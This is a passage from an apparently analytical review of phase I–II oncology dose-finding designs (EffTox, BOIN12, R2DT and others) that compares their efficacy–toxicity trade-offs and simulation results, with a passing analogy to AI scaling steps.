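Without this exception, a trial that starts at a weak dose can end too soon. Suppose the minimum efficacy is 50% and none of the first six patients respond at the two lowest doses. The estimated efficacy curve will then be low everywhere, and may put the untried third dose below the minimum. If every dose fails, the trial stops, and the investigators conclude that the drug does not work after testing only doses too small to work. The exception keeps the third dose available, and if it is the only admissible dose, the next cohort receives it.

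The drawback is that some patients may receive a dose that the model predicts will be ineffective. Thall and Cook accept this because the dose still has to look safe enough and the exception applies to only one dose at a time.

Anyone writing a protocol should check whether their software applies the exception, because neither the 2006 paper nor *trialr* lists it. The 2004 paper is unclear about whether the exception still applies when the investigators make their final recommendation. Presumably it should not, because if it did, they could recommend a dose that no patient had received. The exception also doesn't help when the dose is coming down, which is why Brock and colleagues had to lower their efficacy cut-off to stop the Matchpoint trial ending early.

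### What a cut-off of 0.10 allows

A cut-off of 0.10 is lenient, though it can look strict. Investigators drop a dose only when there is at least a 90% probability that its toxicity exceeds the limit, or at least a 90% probability that its efficacy falls below the minimum. *trialr* describes the aim as excluding a dose only if "we are very sure" that it is inactive or too toxic.

A simplified calculation shows how much evidence this takes. It assumes a single dose, a toxicity limit of 30%, and a prior under which every toxicity rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

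| Patients treated at the dose | Fewest toxicities that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 6 |

If three of six patients suffer toxicity, the dose stays in use, although there is an 87% probability that its true toxicity rate is above 30%. The numbers in an actual EffTox trial would differ somewhat, because its prior carries less weight and the model also uses results from other doses.

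Requiring 90% confidence that a dose is safe would force investigators to stop even if none of the first three patients had a toxicity. In the same calculation, that result gives only a 76% probability that the toxicity rate is below 30%. The dose would need six patients without toxicity to pass, but the trial would stop before the second three could be treated. Thall and colleagues report that cut-offs such as 0.90 or 0.95 produce designs that quickly reject every dose in virtually all cases. They suggest trying values between 0.05 and 0.20 in simulations, and note that the two cut-offs need not be equal.

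So trialists allow a dose until the data count strongly enough against it, partly because a small trial could not run if each dose had to be proven acceptable first. Other features of these trials limit the risk to patients or help justify it. A dose becomes less desirable as its estimated toxicity rises, so the next cohort will often get a lower dose well before the current one is ruled out. Only a few patients receive each dose before the next review. The patients also often have poor alternatives. In the leukaemia trial, median survival on standard treatment was 6 to 9 months for those with the worst outlook. Any of these conditions may be missing in an AI scaling step.

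Even in medicine, the lenient cut-off can lead trials to recommend doses that are too toxic. Thall and colleagues simulated the leukaemia trial, which had a 50% toxicity limit, for a drug with no acceptable dose. Only 68% of runs correctly stopped without recommending a dose, and nearly 10% ended with a recommended dose that harmed at least three-quarters of patients. In one of MD Anderson's prostate cancer scenarios, the design selected a dose with 40% toxicity in 37% of runs, although the limit was 30%. That result seems to conflict with the tutorial's description of doses at or slightly above the limit as difficult to select. A protocol that lists "maximum toxicity 30%" therefore does not mean that the trial will reliably reject a dose above 30%.

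### Twelve cohorts, step by step

Thall and colleagues made up a set of results for the leukaemia trial to show how the dose might change. There were four doses and twelve cohorts of three, starting at dose 2. Two of the first three patients had both a response and toxicity, so the next cohort went down to dose 1, where one patient had toxicity and nobody responded. A rule based only on toxicity would have stayed there, but EffTox moved up to dose 3. The table picks up the trial at that point. (The paper's efficacy estimates for the first two cohorts do not fit the outcomes it lists: it puts dose 2 below 5% after two of three patients responded to it.)

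| Cohort | Dose given | Responses | Toxicities | Dose 3: efficacy, toxicity, desirability | Dose 4: efficacy, toxicity, desirability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 57%, 31%, 0.14 | 77%, 33%, 0.24 | Move to dose 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 68%, 56%, −0.26 | 87%, 66%, −0.37 | Return to dose 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67%, 42%, 0.01 | 87%, 51%, −0.06 | Stay at dose 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 53%, 34%, 0.04 | 78%, 41%, 0.09 | Move to dose 4 |
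| 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 50%, 44%, −0.14 | 75%, 57%, −0.23 | Return to dose 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 58%, 36%, 0.05 | 81%, 49%, −0.05 | Recommend dose 3 |

The decision after cohort 6 makes sense when one considers both outcomes. Nobody at dose 3 responded and nobody was harmed, so the estimates of efficacy and toxicity both fell, which made the higher dose more attractive.

The final estimates for dose 4 are more worrying. All six patients who received that dose suffered toxicity, yet the model's estimate of its toxicity rate is 49%, just under the limit, and it remains the second most desirable dose. If the true rate were 49%, six toxicities in six patients would happen only about once in 70 trials. At dose 3, 5 of 24 patients (21%) had toxicity, but the model's estimate is 36%. The toxicity curve has only two parameters, and the toxicities at doses 1 and 2 had already made it fairly flat, so it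 cannot bend sharply enough to fit a sudden jump between doses 3 and 4. Thall and colleagues explain the high ranking of dose 4 by its five responses in six patients, but the ranking also depends on a toxicity estimate that the data at that dose contradict. If harm might appear abruptly above some dose, the statistician should include that possibility in the simulations or use a more flexible curve.

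### The 2004 simulations

In the stroke simulations, Thall and Cook ran EffTox and the 1998 Thall–Russell rule with up to 72 patients and the same limits of 50% efficacy and 10% toxicity. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each design selected each dose for two more of their six scenarios.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | No dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenario 1:** true efficacy, toxicity | 5%, 1% | 20%, 2% | 35%, 3% | 60%, 4% | 80%, 5% | |
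| Thall–Russell | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 52.9 | 9.0 | 32.1 |
| EffTox | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 92.8 | 0.7 |
| **Scenario 3:** true efficacy, toxicity | 20%, 2% | 40%, 3% | 60%, 4% | 68%, 6% | 74%, 20% | |
| Thall–Russell | 0 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 53.8 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| EffTox | 0 | 1.6 | 32.2 | 49.4 | 15.7 | 1.0 |

In scenario 1, the drug is safe at every dose but works well only at the top dose. EffTox selected that dose in 92.8% of runs, compared with 9.0% for the older rule. The older rule also stopped without selecting a dose in nearly a third of runs, because the three lowest doses were all below 50% efficacy. With the old probability model, the new rule stopped without selecting a dose in only 3.1% of runs and selected the top dose in 74.2%. Exempting the untried dose from the efficacy test probably explains most of the drop in early stopping, because the two tests were otherwise the same.

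EffTox did worse than the older rule in scenario 3, where the best choice is dose 4 and moving to dose 5 adds 6 responses and 14 toxicities per 100 patients. EffTox selected dose 5 in 15.7% of runs, against 0.8% for the older rule, and was slightly less likely to select dose 4. It treated an average of 16 patients at dose 5 instead of about 4, which works out to roughly 5.7 toxicities per trial compared with 3.9. A toxicity rate of 20% is twice the limit, though Thall and Cook describe it as "slightly above" the limit.

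The more flexible probability model is partly to blame. When Thall and Cook kept the older model, the new rule selected dose 5 in only 6.5% of runs and dose 4 in 71.6%. They then fitted both models to an artificial data set built to match scenario 3, and the older model fitted far better, with odds of 50 to 1 in its favor. They conclude that the older model happened to suit this scenario, which seems right, but investigators planning a real trial don't know which scenario they are in. A design that selects better doses when the drug is safe will sometimes select too high a dose when it is not, and the simulations give rough estimates of both the benefit and the risk.

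Thall and Cook simulated the graft-versus-host trial with up to 36 patients, requiring at least 20% efficacy and at most 40% toxicity for a dose to be acceptable. In the scenario with no acceptable dose, toxicity ranged from 50% at the lowest dose to 87% at the highest. The design stopped without recommending a dose in 94.5% of runs, after an average of 17.4 patients. About 11 of those patients would have suffered toxicity before the trial reached 90% certainty that the doses were unacceptable.

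Thall and Cook say that the design made a correct decision at least 94% of the time in all six graft-versus-host scenarios. That is true only if the toxicity limit is applied loosely. In one scenario, the lowest dose had 45% efficacy and 5% toxicity, and the next dose had 50% efficacy and 45% toxicity. The design selected the higher of these two doses in 27% of runs, even though its toxicity is over the 40% limit. Per 100 patients, that dose harms 40 more than the lowest dose does and produces only 5 more responses.

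### When responders are also the patients harmed

All these graft-versus-host results assume that efficacy and toxicity are unrelated. Thall and Cook also tested associated outcomes, using a scenario in which the top dose was clearly the best, with 80% efficacy and 22% toxicity, compared with 50% and 16% at the third dose. They varied ψ but kept the overall rates at every dose fixed, so the best dose stayed the same. The first column below shows the association's effect at the second dose, where 28% of all patients respond.

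| Response rate among patients with toxicity, second dose | Runs selecting dose 3 | Runs selecting dose 4 (best) |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 64.0% | 35.6% |
| 21% | 69.4% | 30.4% |
| 28% (unrelated) | 13.6% | 86.0% |
| 35% | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| 42% | 82.0% | 15.8% |

Even a moderate association cut the selection of the best dose by half or more. Thall and Cook argue that this is desirable because an association in either direction makes doses less likely to pass the admissibility tests, which suits a trial meant to control toxicity while achieving a minimum level of efficacy. But the top dose was well within both limits, and passing it over avoids 6 toxicities per 100 patients while losing 30 responses. The pattern is also irregular, since 17.8% of runs ended with no dose under the moderate positive association but almost none did under the stronger one. This could as easily be due to a numerical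 problem in the simulations as to a property of the design.

Later work suggests that the problem is not inherent in this kind of model. Cunanan and Koopmeiners (2014), in *Evaluating the performance of copula models in phase I-II clinical trials*, simulated trials of up to 45 patients with the same formula for association and nearly the same rule for choosing doses. In their first scenario, the design selected the best dose in 50%, 46% and 51% of runs as the association went from none to strong. A model that assumed no association did about as well, at 48%, 50% and 52%. They found that a trial of this size contains too little information to estimate the association reliably, so modeling it gains very little.

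Their study covers only positive associations and uses a different prior and contour, so it does not explain what went wrong in 2004. It still gives a team a reasonable case for leaving ψ out. A team that keeps ψ should simulate several strengths of association, since the problem did not appear in the six main graft-versus-host scenarios.

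## Utility tables, toxicity ceilings and attitudes to uncertainty

An EffTox contour scores a dose using only the overall rates of efficacy and toxicity. If half of all patients respond and a fifth are harmed, the dose gets the same score whether or not the harmed patients are among the responders. Statisticians who object to this, or who want to ask physicians easier questions, have developed other ways to choose a dose from the two outcomes.

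### Scoring patients instead of rates

A utility table assigns a number to each of the four possible outcomes for a patient, and a dose's score is the average for the patients who receive it. Hall and colleagues, who planned the Leeds myeloma trial, discuss a table that is thought likely to work in many settings. This section applies it to doses 4 and 5 from the prostate cancer scenario, assuming that efficacy and toxicity are unrelated.

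| Outcome | Utility | Share of patients at 80% efficacy, 20% toxicity | Share of patients at 90% efficacy, 30% toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy alone | 1 | 64% | 63% |
| Both | 0.5 | 16% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.3 | 16% | 7% |
| Toxicity alone | 0 | 4% | 3% |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.77** | **0.79** |

The second dose comes out slightly ahead, as it did under the corrected prostate contour. It would stay ahead until its toxicity reached about 34%, compared with 33% under that contour.

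The main attraction of the table is that physicians score outcomes in patients, which are more familiar to them than pairs of probabilities. But the scores still imply an exchange rate between efficacy and toxicity, and the physician may not notice its consequences. The Leeds clinicians had rejected their contour as too flat, but they found this table's lines of equal score too steep above their toxicity limit and strongly preferred the doses with less toxicity. The table gives a dose with 70% efficacy and 40% toxicity the same score as one with 95% efficacy and 72% toxicity.

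### BOIN12 and the printed rule

BOIN12 is a design that turns a utility table into instructions a clinic can follow without running any software. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs*, set out its steps. The recommended scores are 100 for efficacy alone, 60 for both, 40 for neither and 0 for toxicity alone. Because the two middle scores add up to 100, a dose's average score is

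40 × (1 − πT) + 60 × πE

Ten more responses per 100 patients are therefore worth 15 more toxicities, whatever the starting rates. The association between the outcomes also drops out of the calculation, so nobody has to estimate it.

During the trial, BOIN12 treats each patient's score as a fraction of a success. If one of three patients has efficacy alone, one has both efficacy and toxicity, and one has neither, their scores total 200, which counts as two successes in three patients. The design then calculates the probability that the dose's true average score exceeds a fixed benchmark. With an illustrative benchmark of 60 and the uniform prior that is the default in software by Bhushan and Brock, this probability is 52%, compared with 40% for an untried dose. If all three patients had neither efficacy nor toxicity, it would be under 25%, so an untried dose above it would look better.

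The statistician ranks all possible results by this probability. The next dose depends on the rank and on how the observed toxicity rate at the current dose compares with two boundaries from BOIN, an earlier design based only on toxicity.

1. If the toxicity rate is at or above the upper boundary, the next cohort goes down one dose, even if every patient responded.
2. If the rate is at or below the lower boundary, the next cohort gets whichever of three doses ranks highest: the current one, the one below or the one above.
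3. Between the boundaries, the same three doses compete until six patients have received the current dose. After that, the trial may stay or go down, but not up.
4. If at least nine patients have received the current dose, its toxicity rate is below the upper boundary and nobody has tried the next dose up, the next cohort goes up regardless of rank.

A dose's rank depends only on outcomes in the patients who received it, so the statistician can tabulate the ranks for every possible outcome before the trial. *BOIN12* (2020), which introduced the design, presents this as one of its most appealing features. The table goes into the protocol, and clinicians use it to look up the next dose. An ethics committee can read the rule before anyone is treated, whereas an EffTox decision requires refitting a model after each cohort. The drawback is that BOIN12 does not use responses at neighbouring doses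 to estimate a dose's benefit.

Like the 1998 Thall–Russell rule, BOIN12 barely distinguishes between two doses that are both almost certain to beat its benchmark. The fourth instruction partly protects against this, and the final recommendation uses estimated average scores instead of ranks.

BOIN12 protects patients with rules that are separate from its scores. It drops a dose and all higher doses when the probability that the dose's toxicity exceeds the maximum is above 95%. Sun and colleagues set that maximum at 35% in the original design. The test is very lenient. With a uniform prior, four toxicities in six patients give a probability of 94%, so the dose would stay in the trial. The first instruction protects patients more, since it would still move the next cohort to a lower dose.

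### A ceiling with no exchange rate below it

A utility table can also give toxicity no weight. If every patient who responds scores 100 and every other patient scores 0, the best dose is the most effective one, and only a separate ceiling limits toxicity. Wages and Tait (2014) proposed such a design in *Seamless Phase I/II Adaptive Design For Oncology Trials of Molecularly Targeted Agents*. The design keeps the doses whose estimated toxicity is at or below the ceiling and picks the one with the highest estimated efficacy.

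The design in Wages's slides, *Early-phase Dose-finding Design for Molecularly Targeted Agents* (2013), models toxicity with a single rising curve, as in the continual reassessment method. Efficacy may peak or level off anywhere, so the design fits a separate curve for each possibility. Six doses require 11 curves, six with a peak at one of the doses and five with a plateau. After each cohort, the efficacy estimates come from the curve with the highest posterior probability. The trial randomises early patients among the acceptable doses, with better odds for the doses that look more effective, so that it does not settle on one dose too soon. Later patients all get the dose that looks best.

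Wages simulated trials of 30 patients with a toxicity ceiling of 35%. The first ten patients were randomised. Efficacy at the five doses was 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 55%, and only toxicity changed between scenarios.

| Toxicity at dose 4, the most effective | Runs selecting dose 4 | Runs selecting dose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 24% | 53% |
| 30% | 50% | 29% |
| 20% | 62% | 19% |

In the first row, dose 3 is the right answer and dose 4 is well over the ceiling, yet the design selected dose 4 in nearly a quarter of runs. It did so even though it compares its best estimate of toxicity with the ceiling, a much stricter rule than EffTox's cut-off. Thirty patients are too few to enforce a ceiling reliably.

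The advantage of a ceiling is that a clinical team has to agree on only one number, which many teams already have from toxicity-only trials. A ceiling is reasonable when toxicities below it are brief and treatable. Otherwise the rule has a serious fault, because it accepts any increase in toxicity up to the ceiling for the smallest gain in efficacy. For the invented drug in the first section, with a 30% ceiling and known true rates, it would prefer dose 4 (53% efficacy, 29% toxicity), which is also the maximum tolerated dose, to dose 2 (50% and 10%). A real trial might well fit an efficacy plateau and choose the less toxic dose 2, but only because it would have too little data to detect a difference of three percentage points in efficacy.

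The prior can push the other way. *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* treats the Wages–Tait rule as a choice of the lower of two doses, the maximum tolerated dose and the most effective one. A statistician might set each prior so that all M doses are equally likely, expecting this to be neutral. But the probability that dose d is the lower of the two is then

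(2(M − d) + 1) / M²

With five doses, the lowest starts with a 36% chance of being the recommended dose and the highest with 4%. The paper corrects this by setting the two priors together, so that each dose starts with a 20% chance.

### A penalty that grows without bound

Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents*, wanted a score that would by itself steer a trial away from very toxic treatments. They were helping to plan a trial for children with high-risk neuroblastoma, a solid tumour. The trial had six schedules for combining immunotherapy with chemotherapy, and clinicians could not say which of the middle three was most toxic. Fitting a curve across the schedules therefore made little sense, so the design assesses each schedule on its own results. Patients with toxicity leave the protocol before efficacy can be measured,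 so there are three possible outcomes: toxicity, efficacy without toxicity, and neither.

The investigators set a target probability for each outcome, and the score measures how far a schedule is from the targets:

g₁²/p₁ + g₂²/p₂ + g₃²/p₃ − 1

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the targets, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the schedule's estimated probabilities, and a lower score is better. As toxicity approaches 100%, p₁ and p₂ approach zero and the score grows without limit. Mozgunov and Jaki aim for 99% efficacy and 1% toxicity. With those targets and 90% efficacy among patients without toxicity, the score is about 1.1 when toxicity is 50%, 9.7 when it is 90% and 106 when it is 99%.

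The penalty gives less protection than it appears to, because its size doesn't matter when investigators use the score only to rank schedules. A schedule that scores 106 comes last, but it would also come last with a score of 10 if the others scored lower. With these targets, g₂ and g₃ are so small that the first term almost entirely determines the ranking, which is then practically the same as under a utility table with 1 for efficacy without toxicity and 0 for every other outcome. For the two prostate doses, the chances of efficacy without toxicity are 64% and 63%, and the less toxic dose ranks slightly higher. The size of the score does matter in a randomised version of the design, which divides the next patients between the two best schedules in inverse proportion to their scores.

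In a simulated trial of 36 patients, the best schedule had 70% efficacy and 15% toxicity, and another had the same efficacy with 30% toxicity. The design chose the best in 62.5% of a million runs and the other in 18.6%. Giving six patients to every schedule and comparing scores at the end found them in 31% and 29% of runs. (The scores printed for this example fit targets of 99.9% and 0.1%, not the stated 99% and 1%, but the ranking is the same.)

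Mozgunov and Jaki still added separate limits. Their safety limit allows a schedule if the probability that its toxicity exceeds 40% is no higher than a threshold. The threshold starts at 100%, which allows any schedule, and falls by two percentage points for each patient treated on that schedule, to a minimum of 30%. After ten patients, for example, it is 80%. EffTox's cut-off stays the same throughout a trial.

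### The objection about uncertainty

Hall and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that contours and utility tables don't account for how uncertain the estimates are. For example, two doses might both have an estimated efficacy of 50%, but one estimate has the weight of about 100 patients behind it, while for the other, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If their toxicity estimates match, EffTox gives both doses the same desirability, because it scores a dose from its average estimates. The physician who drew the contour ranked pairs of known probabilities and was never asked how to choose when the probabilities are unknown.

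The standard theory of such choices comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A physician can rank 100% efficacy above 75%, and 75% above 50%, without valuing the two improvements equally. To compare the improvements, one can ask whether the physician would prefer a dose known to have 75% efficacy or a gamble with equal chances of 50% and 100% efficacy. If a certain 70% is exactly as good as the gamble, then 70% is halfway between 50% and 100% on that physician's utility scale.

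Numbers found in this way are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They exist if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons are never circular. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Finally, mixing two prospects with the same chance of something else does not reverse the preference between them. Such a person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

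If efficacy and toxicity are independent, the average score from a utility table rises linearly with efficacy at any fixed toxicity. Whatever numbers the table contains, a certain 75% efficacy is therefore exactly as good as the gamble, an even chance of 50% or 100%.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the utilities measure. If a drug is equally likely to work half the time or always, a single patient has a 75% chance of responding. So if the table's scores are utilities for patients, the theory requires averaging them. Hall and colleagues instead apply utility to the response rate in a whole population, because everyone who later receives the dose will share the same unknown rate. For 1,000 future patients, the choice is between 750 responses for certain and an even chance of 500 or 1,000. A health service that cares only about the average number of responses should be indifferent,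 but one that would find 500 a disaster should take the certain 750, and it needs a score that can reflect that preference.

### Gains, losses and a reference point

R2DT, the method that Hall and colleagues propose, measures each outcome from a reference point. For efficacy, they suggest the rate achieved by current standard treatment, and for toxicity the target rate that a toxicity-only trial would use. In their simulations, the references are 50% and 35%. The value of an efficacy rate, before rescaling to run from 0 to 1, is

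(πE − 0.5)^0.7 for a gain

−2 × (0.5 − πE)^0.7 for a loss

The multiplier of 2 makes a loss count twice as much as a gain of the same size. The power of 0.7 makes each further step away from the reference matter less. Toxicity has a matching formula, with rates below 35% as gains. Calling the rescaled values uE and uT, the utility of a dose is

0.25 uE + 0.15 uT + 0.6 uE uT

If uE and uT were straight lines, this would be an ordinary utility table with 0.25 when both outcomes occur and 0.15 when neither does. After each cohort, the method averages the utility over the posterior instead of calculating it from the average rates. In the example of two doses estimated at 50%, the well-studied dose gets an average uE of about 0.64 and the unknown one about 0.57.

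With these settings, a dose known to have 69% efficacy is as good as one with an even chance of 50% or 100%, which averages 75%. Below the reference, the attitude to risk reverses. A dose known to have 35% efficacy is only as good as one with an even chance of 10% or 50%, which averages 30%, so the method can favour a riskier dose when every option is worse than standard treatment. Hall and colleagues concede that this may seem counter-intuitive. Some patients with no good options would agree with it, but a team should ask its clinicians before adopting it.

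The physician has to provide ten settings, compared with two for a utility table. These are the two reference points, answers to three questions about gambles for each outcome, and two pairs of equally good doses. Hall and colleagues report that a clinician understood the questions in a preliminary exercise. The simulations use a fictitious example, so they test how the formula performs but not whether it captures anyone's actual preferences.

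### How R2DT performed

Each simulated trial had four doses, from 20 to 50 mg/kg, and enrolled up to 45 patients in cohorts of three, starting at the lowest dose. Hall and colleagues ran 2,000 trials in each of ten scenarios to compare R2DT with the 0.25/0.15 utility table, using the same probability model and prior for both. At first, both designs kept the usual limits of at least 50% efficacy and at most 40% toxicity. The best dose was the one with the highest utility within those limits.

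| Scenario | Best dose (efficacy, toxicity) | R2DT correct | Utility table correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 mg/kg (85%, 15%) | 86.2% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 50 mg/kg (55%, 15%) | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 40 mg/kg (75%, 23%) | 54.9% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 40 mg/kg (51%, 23%) | 28.0% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 20 mg/kg (55%, 35%) | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 20 mg/kg (60%, 26%) | 31.0% | 39.1% |
| 7 | 40 mg/kg (70%, 23%) | 46.9% | 27.9% |
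| 8 | 30 mg/kg (60%, 35%) | 61.4% | 50.8% |
| 9 | None, all too toxic | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| 10 | None, all too weak | 45.7% | 44.9% |

The largest gain, in scenario 3, is less impressive than it looks. The utility table usually led to the next dose up, which has 85% efficacy and 35% toxicity, but it scores the two doses almost equally (0.65 and 0.64). Under the 0.5/0.3 table, the higher dose is the better one. R2DT did better here mainly because it favours one dose more strongly.

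Scenario 7 is more convincing. Efficacy is 70% at both of the top two doses, but toxicity rises from 23% to 35%, so the higher dose is clearly worse. The utility table selected the higher dose in 58.6% of runs, and R2DT selected it in 36.9%.

R2DT did worse in scenarios 1, 2 and 6. In the first two, the drug is safe and the top dose is best, but R2DT is slower to move up. After 12 patients, fewer of its trials favoured the top dose in each of the six scenarios that Hall and colleagues tracked. Avoiding uncertain doses makes sense when choosing a dose for future patients, but during a trial those are the doses investigators most need to learn about. In scenario 6, efficacy barely changes with dose, and R2DT too often picked 30 mg/kg, which has 35% toxicity, over the safer 20 mg/kg.

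Both designs did badly in scenario 5, where the three higher doses exceed the toxicity limit but are much more effective. R2DT recommended one of these doses in 72% of runs, and the utility table did so in 77%. The prior was centred on the average of the first six scenarios, so a team whose guesses were further off might see worse results.

### Can the separate limits go?

Hall and colleagues regard admissibility limits as a fix for scores that don't reflect clinical judgement, and hope that a better score can make the limits unnecessary. They tested a version of R2DT that never excludes individual doses. The trial stops only when every dose has more than a 90% probability that its utility is below a set minimum. They tried three minimums, equal to the utilities of 50% efficacy with 35% toxicity (0.58), 70% efficacy with 40% toxicity (0.62) and 90% efficacy with 40% toxicity (0.69).

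| Result | Separate limits | Minimum 0.58 | Minimum 0.62 | Minimum 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 9: stopped, correctly, with no dose | 41.2% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| Scenario 9: chose a dose with 57% toxicity or more | 19.1% | 34.3% | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| Scenario 8: chose 30 mg/kg | 59.4% | 41.3% | 39.4% | 32.0% |
| Scenario 2: chose 50 mg/kg | 64.5% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

(The paper gives 52.9% in one place and 41.2% in another for the same design in scenario 9, without explaining the difference. The table uses the figures that were reported alongside the new rule.)

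With the lowest minimum, the trial stops slightly more often for a drug that is too toxic at every dose. However, when it fails to stop, it is much more likely to recommend one of the worst doses. The strictest minimum fixes this, but it also leads trials to reject more drugs that the old limits would have accepted. In scenario 8, 54% of trials with this minimum end without selecting a dose. By that standard, this is correct, because the utility of 30 mg/kg is only 0.66, but a team that considers 60% efficacy and 35% toxicity acceptable would lose a useful drug.

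A minimum utility is still a limit, but unlike the separate limits, it lets efficacy offset toxicity. Under the 0.58 minimum, a dose that harms 51% of patients is acceptable if 90% respond, although the original toxicity limit was 40%. The problem is worse with an ordinary utility table. When Hall and colleagues gave the 0.25/0.15 table a minimum through the same point, the three most toxic doses in scenario 9, with toxicity of 57% to 70%, all counted as acceptable. R2DT does better because its utility falls steeply around the reference points, which lie at or near the original limits, so the curve does much of what the separate limits did. Raising efficacy from 49% to 51%, for example, adds about six times as much to uE as raising it from 80% to 82%.

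R2DT also keeps the rule against skipping untried doses during escalation, because an early model may be wrong. The same reasoning supports a separate toxicity limit. Because that limit does not depend on the efficacy estimate, overestimating the benefit cannot make a dangerous dose look acceptable.

A team can reasonably use a minimum utility if it has explicitly asked its clinicians whether they would accept 51% toxicity for a high enough response rate, and they said yes. If they said no response rate would justify that much toxicity, the toxicity limit has to stay separate from the utility score.

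## How the designs perform in simulations and in real trials

A real trial cannot show whether its design chose the right dose, because nobody learns the true efficacy and toxicity of every dose. Almost all the evidence for efficacy–toxicity designs therefore comes from simulations, and authors usually report the share of runs that selected the best dose. But a design can raise that share by treating more patients at toxic doses, or by nearly always recommending a dose, even when no dose is acceptable.

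### Against rules that look only at toxicity

The obvious alternatives are the 3+3 rule and the continual reassessment method, which both choose doses based on toxicity alone. Yan, Thall and colleagues call this problematic in *Phase I–II clinical trial design* (2017). Thall co-invented EffTox, a competing design, so the claim is worth checking independently.

For the 3+3 rule, a short calculation is enough. The invented drug in the first section had toxicity of 5%, 10%, 18% and 29% at its four doses, and its efficacy levelled off after dose 2, which most people would therefore want. The simplest version of the rule moves past a dose if none of three patients has a toxicity, or if one does and none of the next three do. If the toxicity probability is p, the chance of moving on is

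(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

The rule would then recommend dose 1 in 9% of trials, dose 2 in 22%, dose 3 in 32%, dose 4 in 34%, and no dose in 3%. Two-thirds of trials would therefore end with dose 3 or 4, which harm more patients than dose 2 for almost no extra benefit. A continual reassessment method with a 30% target would target dose 4, so improving its accuracy would make it pick the wrong dose for this drug more often.

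The continual reassessment method may not be very accurate. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with three doses, at most 18 patients and a toxicity limit of one in three. Averaged over six sets of true toxicity rates, the 3+3 rule found the maximum tolerated dose in 46% of trials. With cohorts of three, the continual reassessment method averaged 49%, 36% or 46%, depending on which of three priors it used. With the first prior, its success rate ranged from 28% to 92% across the six sets. A statistician who reported only the favourable sets could make the method look far better than the 3+3 rule.

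A team can check which doses its prior favours before treating anyone. *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* offers a general method. It divides the possible parameter values into regions, one for each dose, so that all the values in a region make the same dose the best. The prior probability of a region is the chance, before any data, that its dose is best. A computer then adjusts the prior to bring these chances, μ(d), as close as possible to the team's own beliefs, P(d). It measures the gap by adding up

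μ(d) × ln(μ(d) / P(d))

over all the doses, which gives zero if the two match. For the five-dose prior in the previous section, which favoured the lowest dose, the gap from equal chances is 0.18. The method found suitable priors up to 4,000 times faster than a search over a grid of candidates. For EffTox, a simpler check is to draw parameter values from the prior and count how often each dose has the highest desirability.

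### Seven newer designs on random drugs

Sun and colleagues compared seven designs, none of them their own. UBI, TEPI-2 and PRINTE base each dosing decision on results at the current dose alone, while BOIN-ET, BOIN12, STEIN and uTPI can also compare neighbouring doses. Each simulated trial had four doses and up to 30 patients in cohorts of three. An acceptable dose had at most 35% toxicity and at least 25% efficacy.

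Sun and colleagues drew the true toxicity and efficacy rates at random instead of picking them by hand. Toxicity always rose with dose, and efficacy followed one of four shapes. For each shape, they simulated 40,000 drugs with an acceptable dose and 40,000 without one. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of trials that selected the best dose when there was one.

| Design | Efficacy rises throughout | Same at every dose | Rises, then falls | Rises, then levels off | No acceptable dose: correctly chose none |
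|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOIN-ET | 64 | 62 | 72 | 67 | 21–37 |
| BOIN12 | 63 | 70 | 72 | 68 | 36–42 |
| UBI | 59 | 79 | 68 | 67 | 41–48 |
| TEPI-2 | 62 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 41–48 |
| PRINTE | 64 | 77 | 71 | 70 | 50–61 |
| STEIN | 70 | 70 | 74 | 74 | 22–31 |
| uTPI | 68 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 39–48 |

STEIN did best on every shape of efficacy curve except the flat one, where UBI led. On a flat curve, every dose is equally effective, so the lowest dose is the right choice. This favours UBI, TEPI-2 and PRINTE, which chose too low a dose about 80% of the time when they missed the best one. BOIN-ET chose too low a dose in only 37% of its misses, and it did worst on flat curves.

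Despite its lead there, UBI gave the best dose to fewer than 12 of the 30 patients on average, because it keeps raising the dose when the current one looks both safe and effective. STEIN gave the best dose to about 20.

When a drug had no acceptable dose, STEIN still recommended one in roughly 70% to 80% of trials (last column). PRINTE was much better at rejecting such drugs, but it treated about 7 to 8 patients per trial at doses with toxicity above 45%, compared with 3.5 to 5 for STEIN.

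The choice between these two designs therefore depends on how likely the drug is to have an acceptable dose. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and efficacy keeps rising with dose, STEIN is right more often only when that probability is above about 81%. For efficacy curves that peak or level off, the threshold is about 88%. Researchers can rarely be that confident about a new cancer drug before its first trial.

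### What the chosen scenarios leave out

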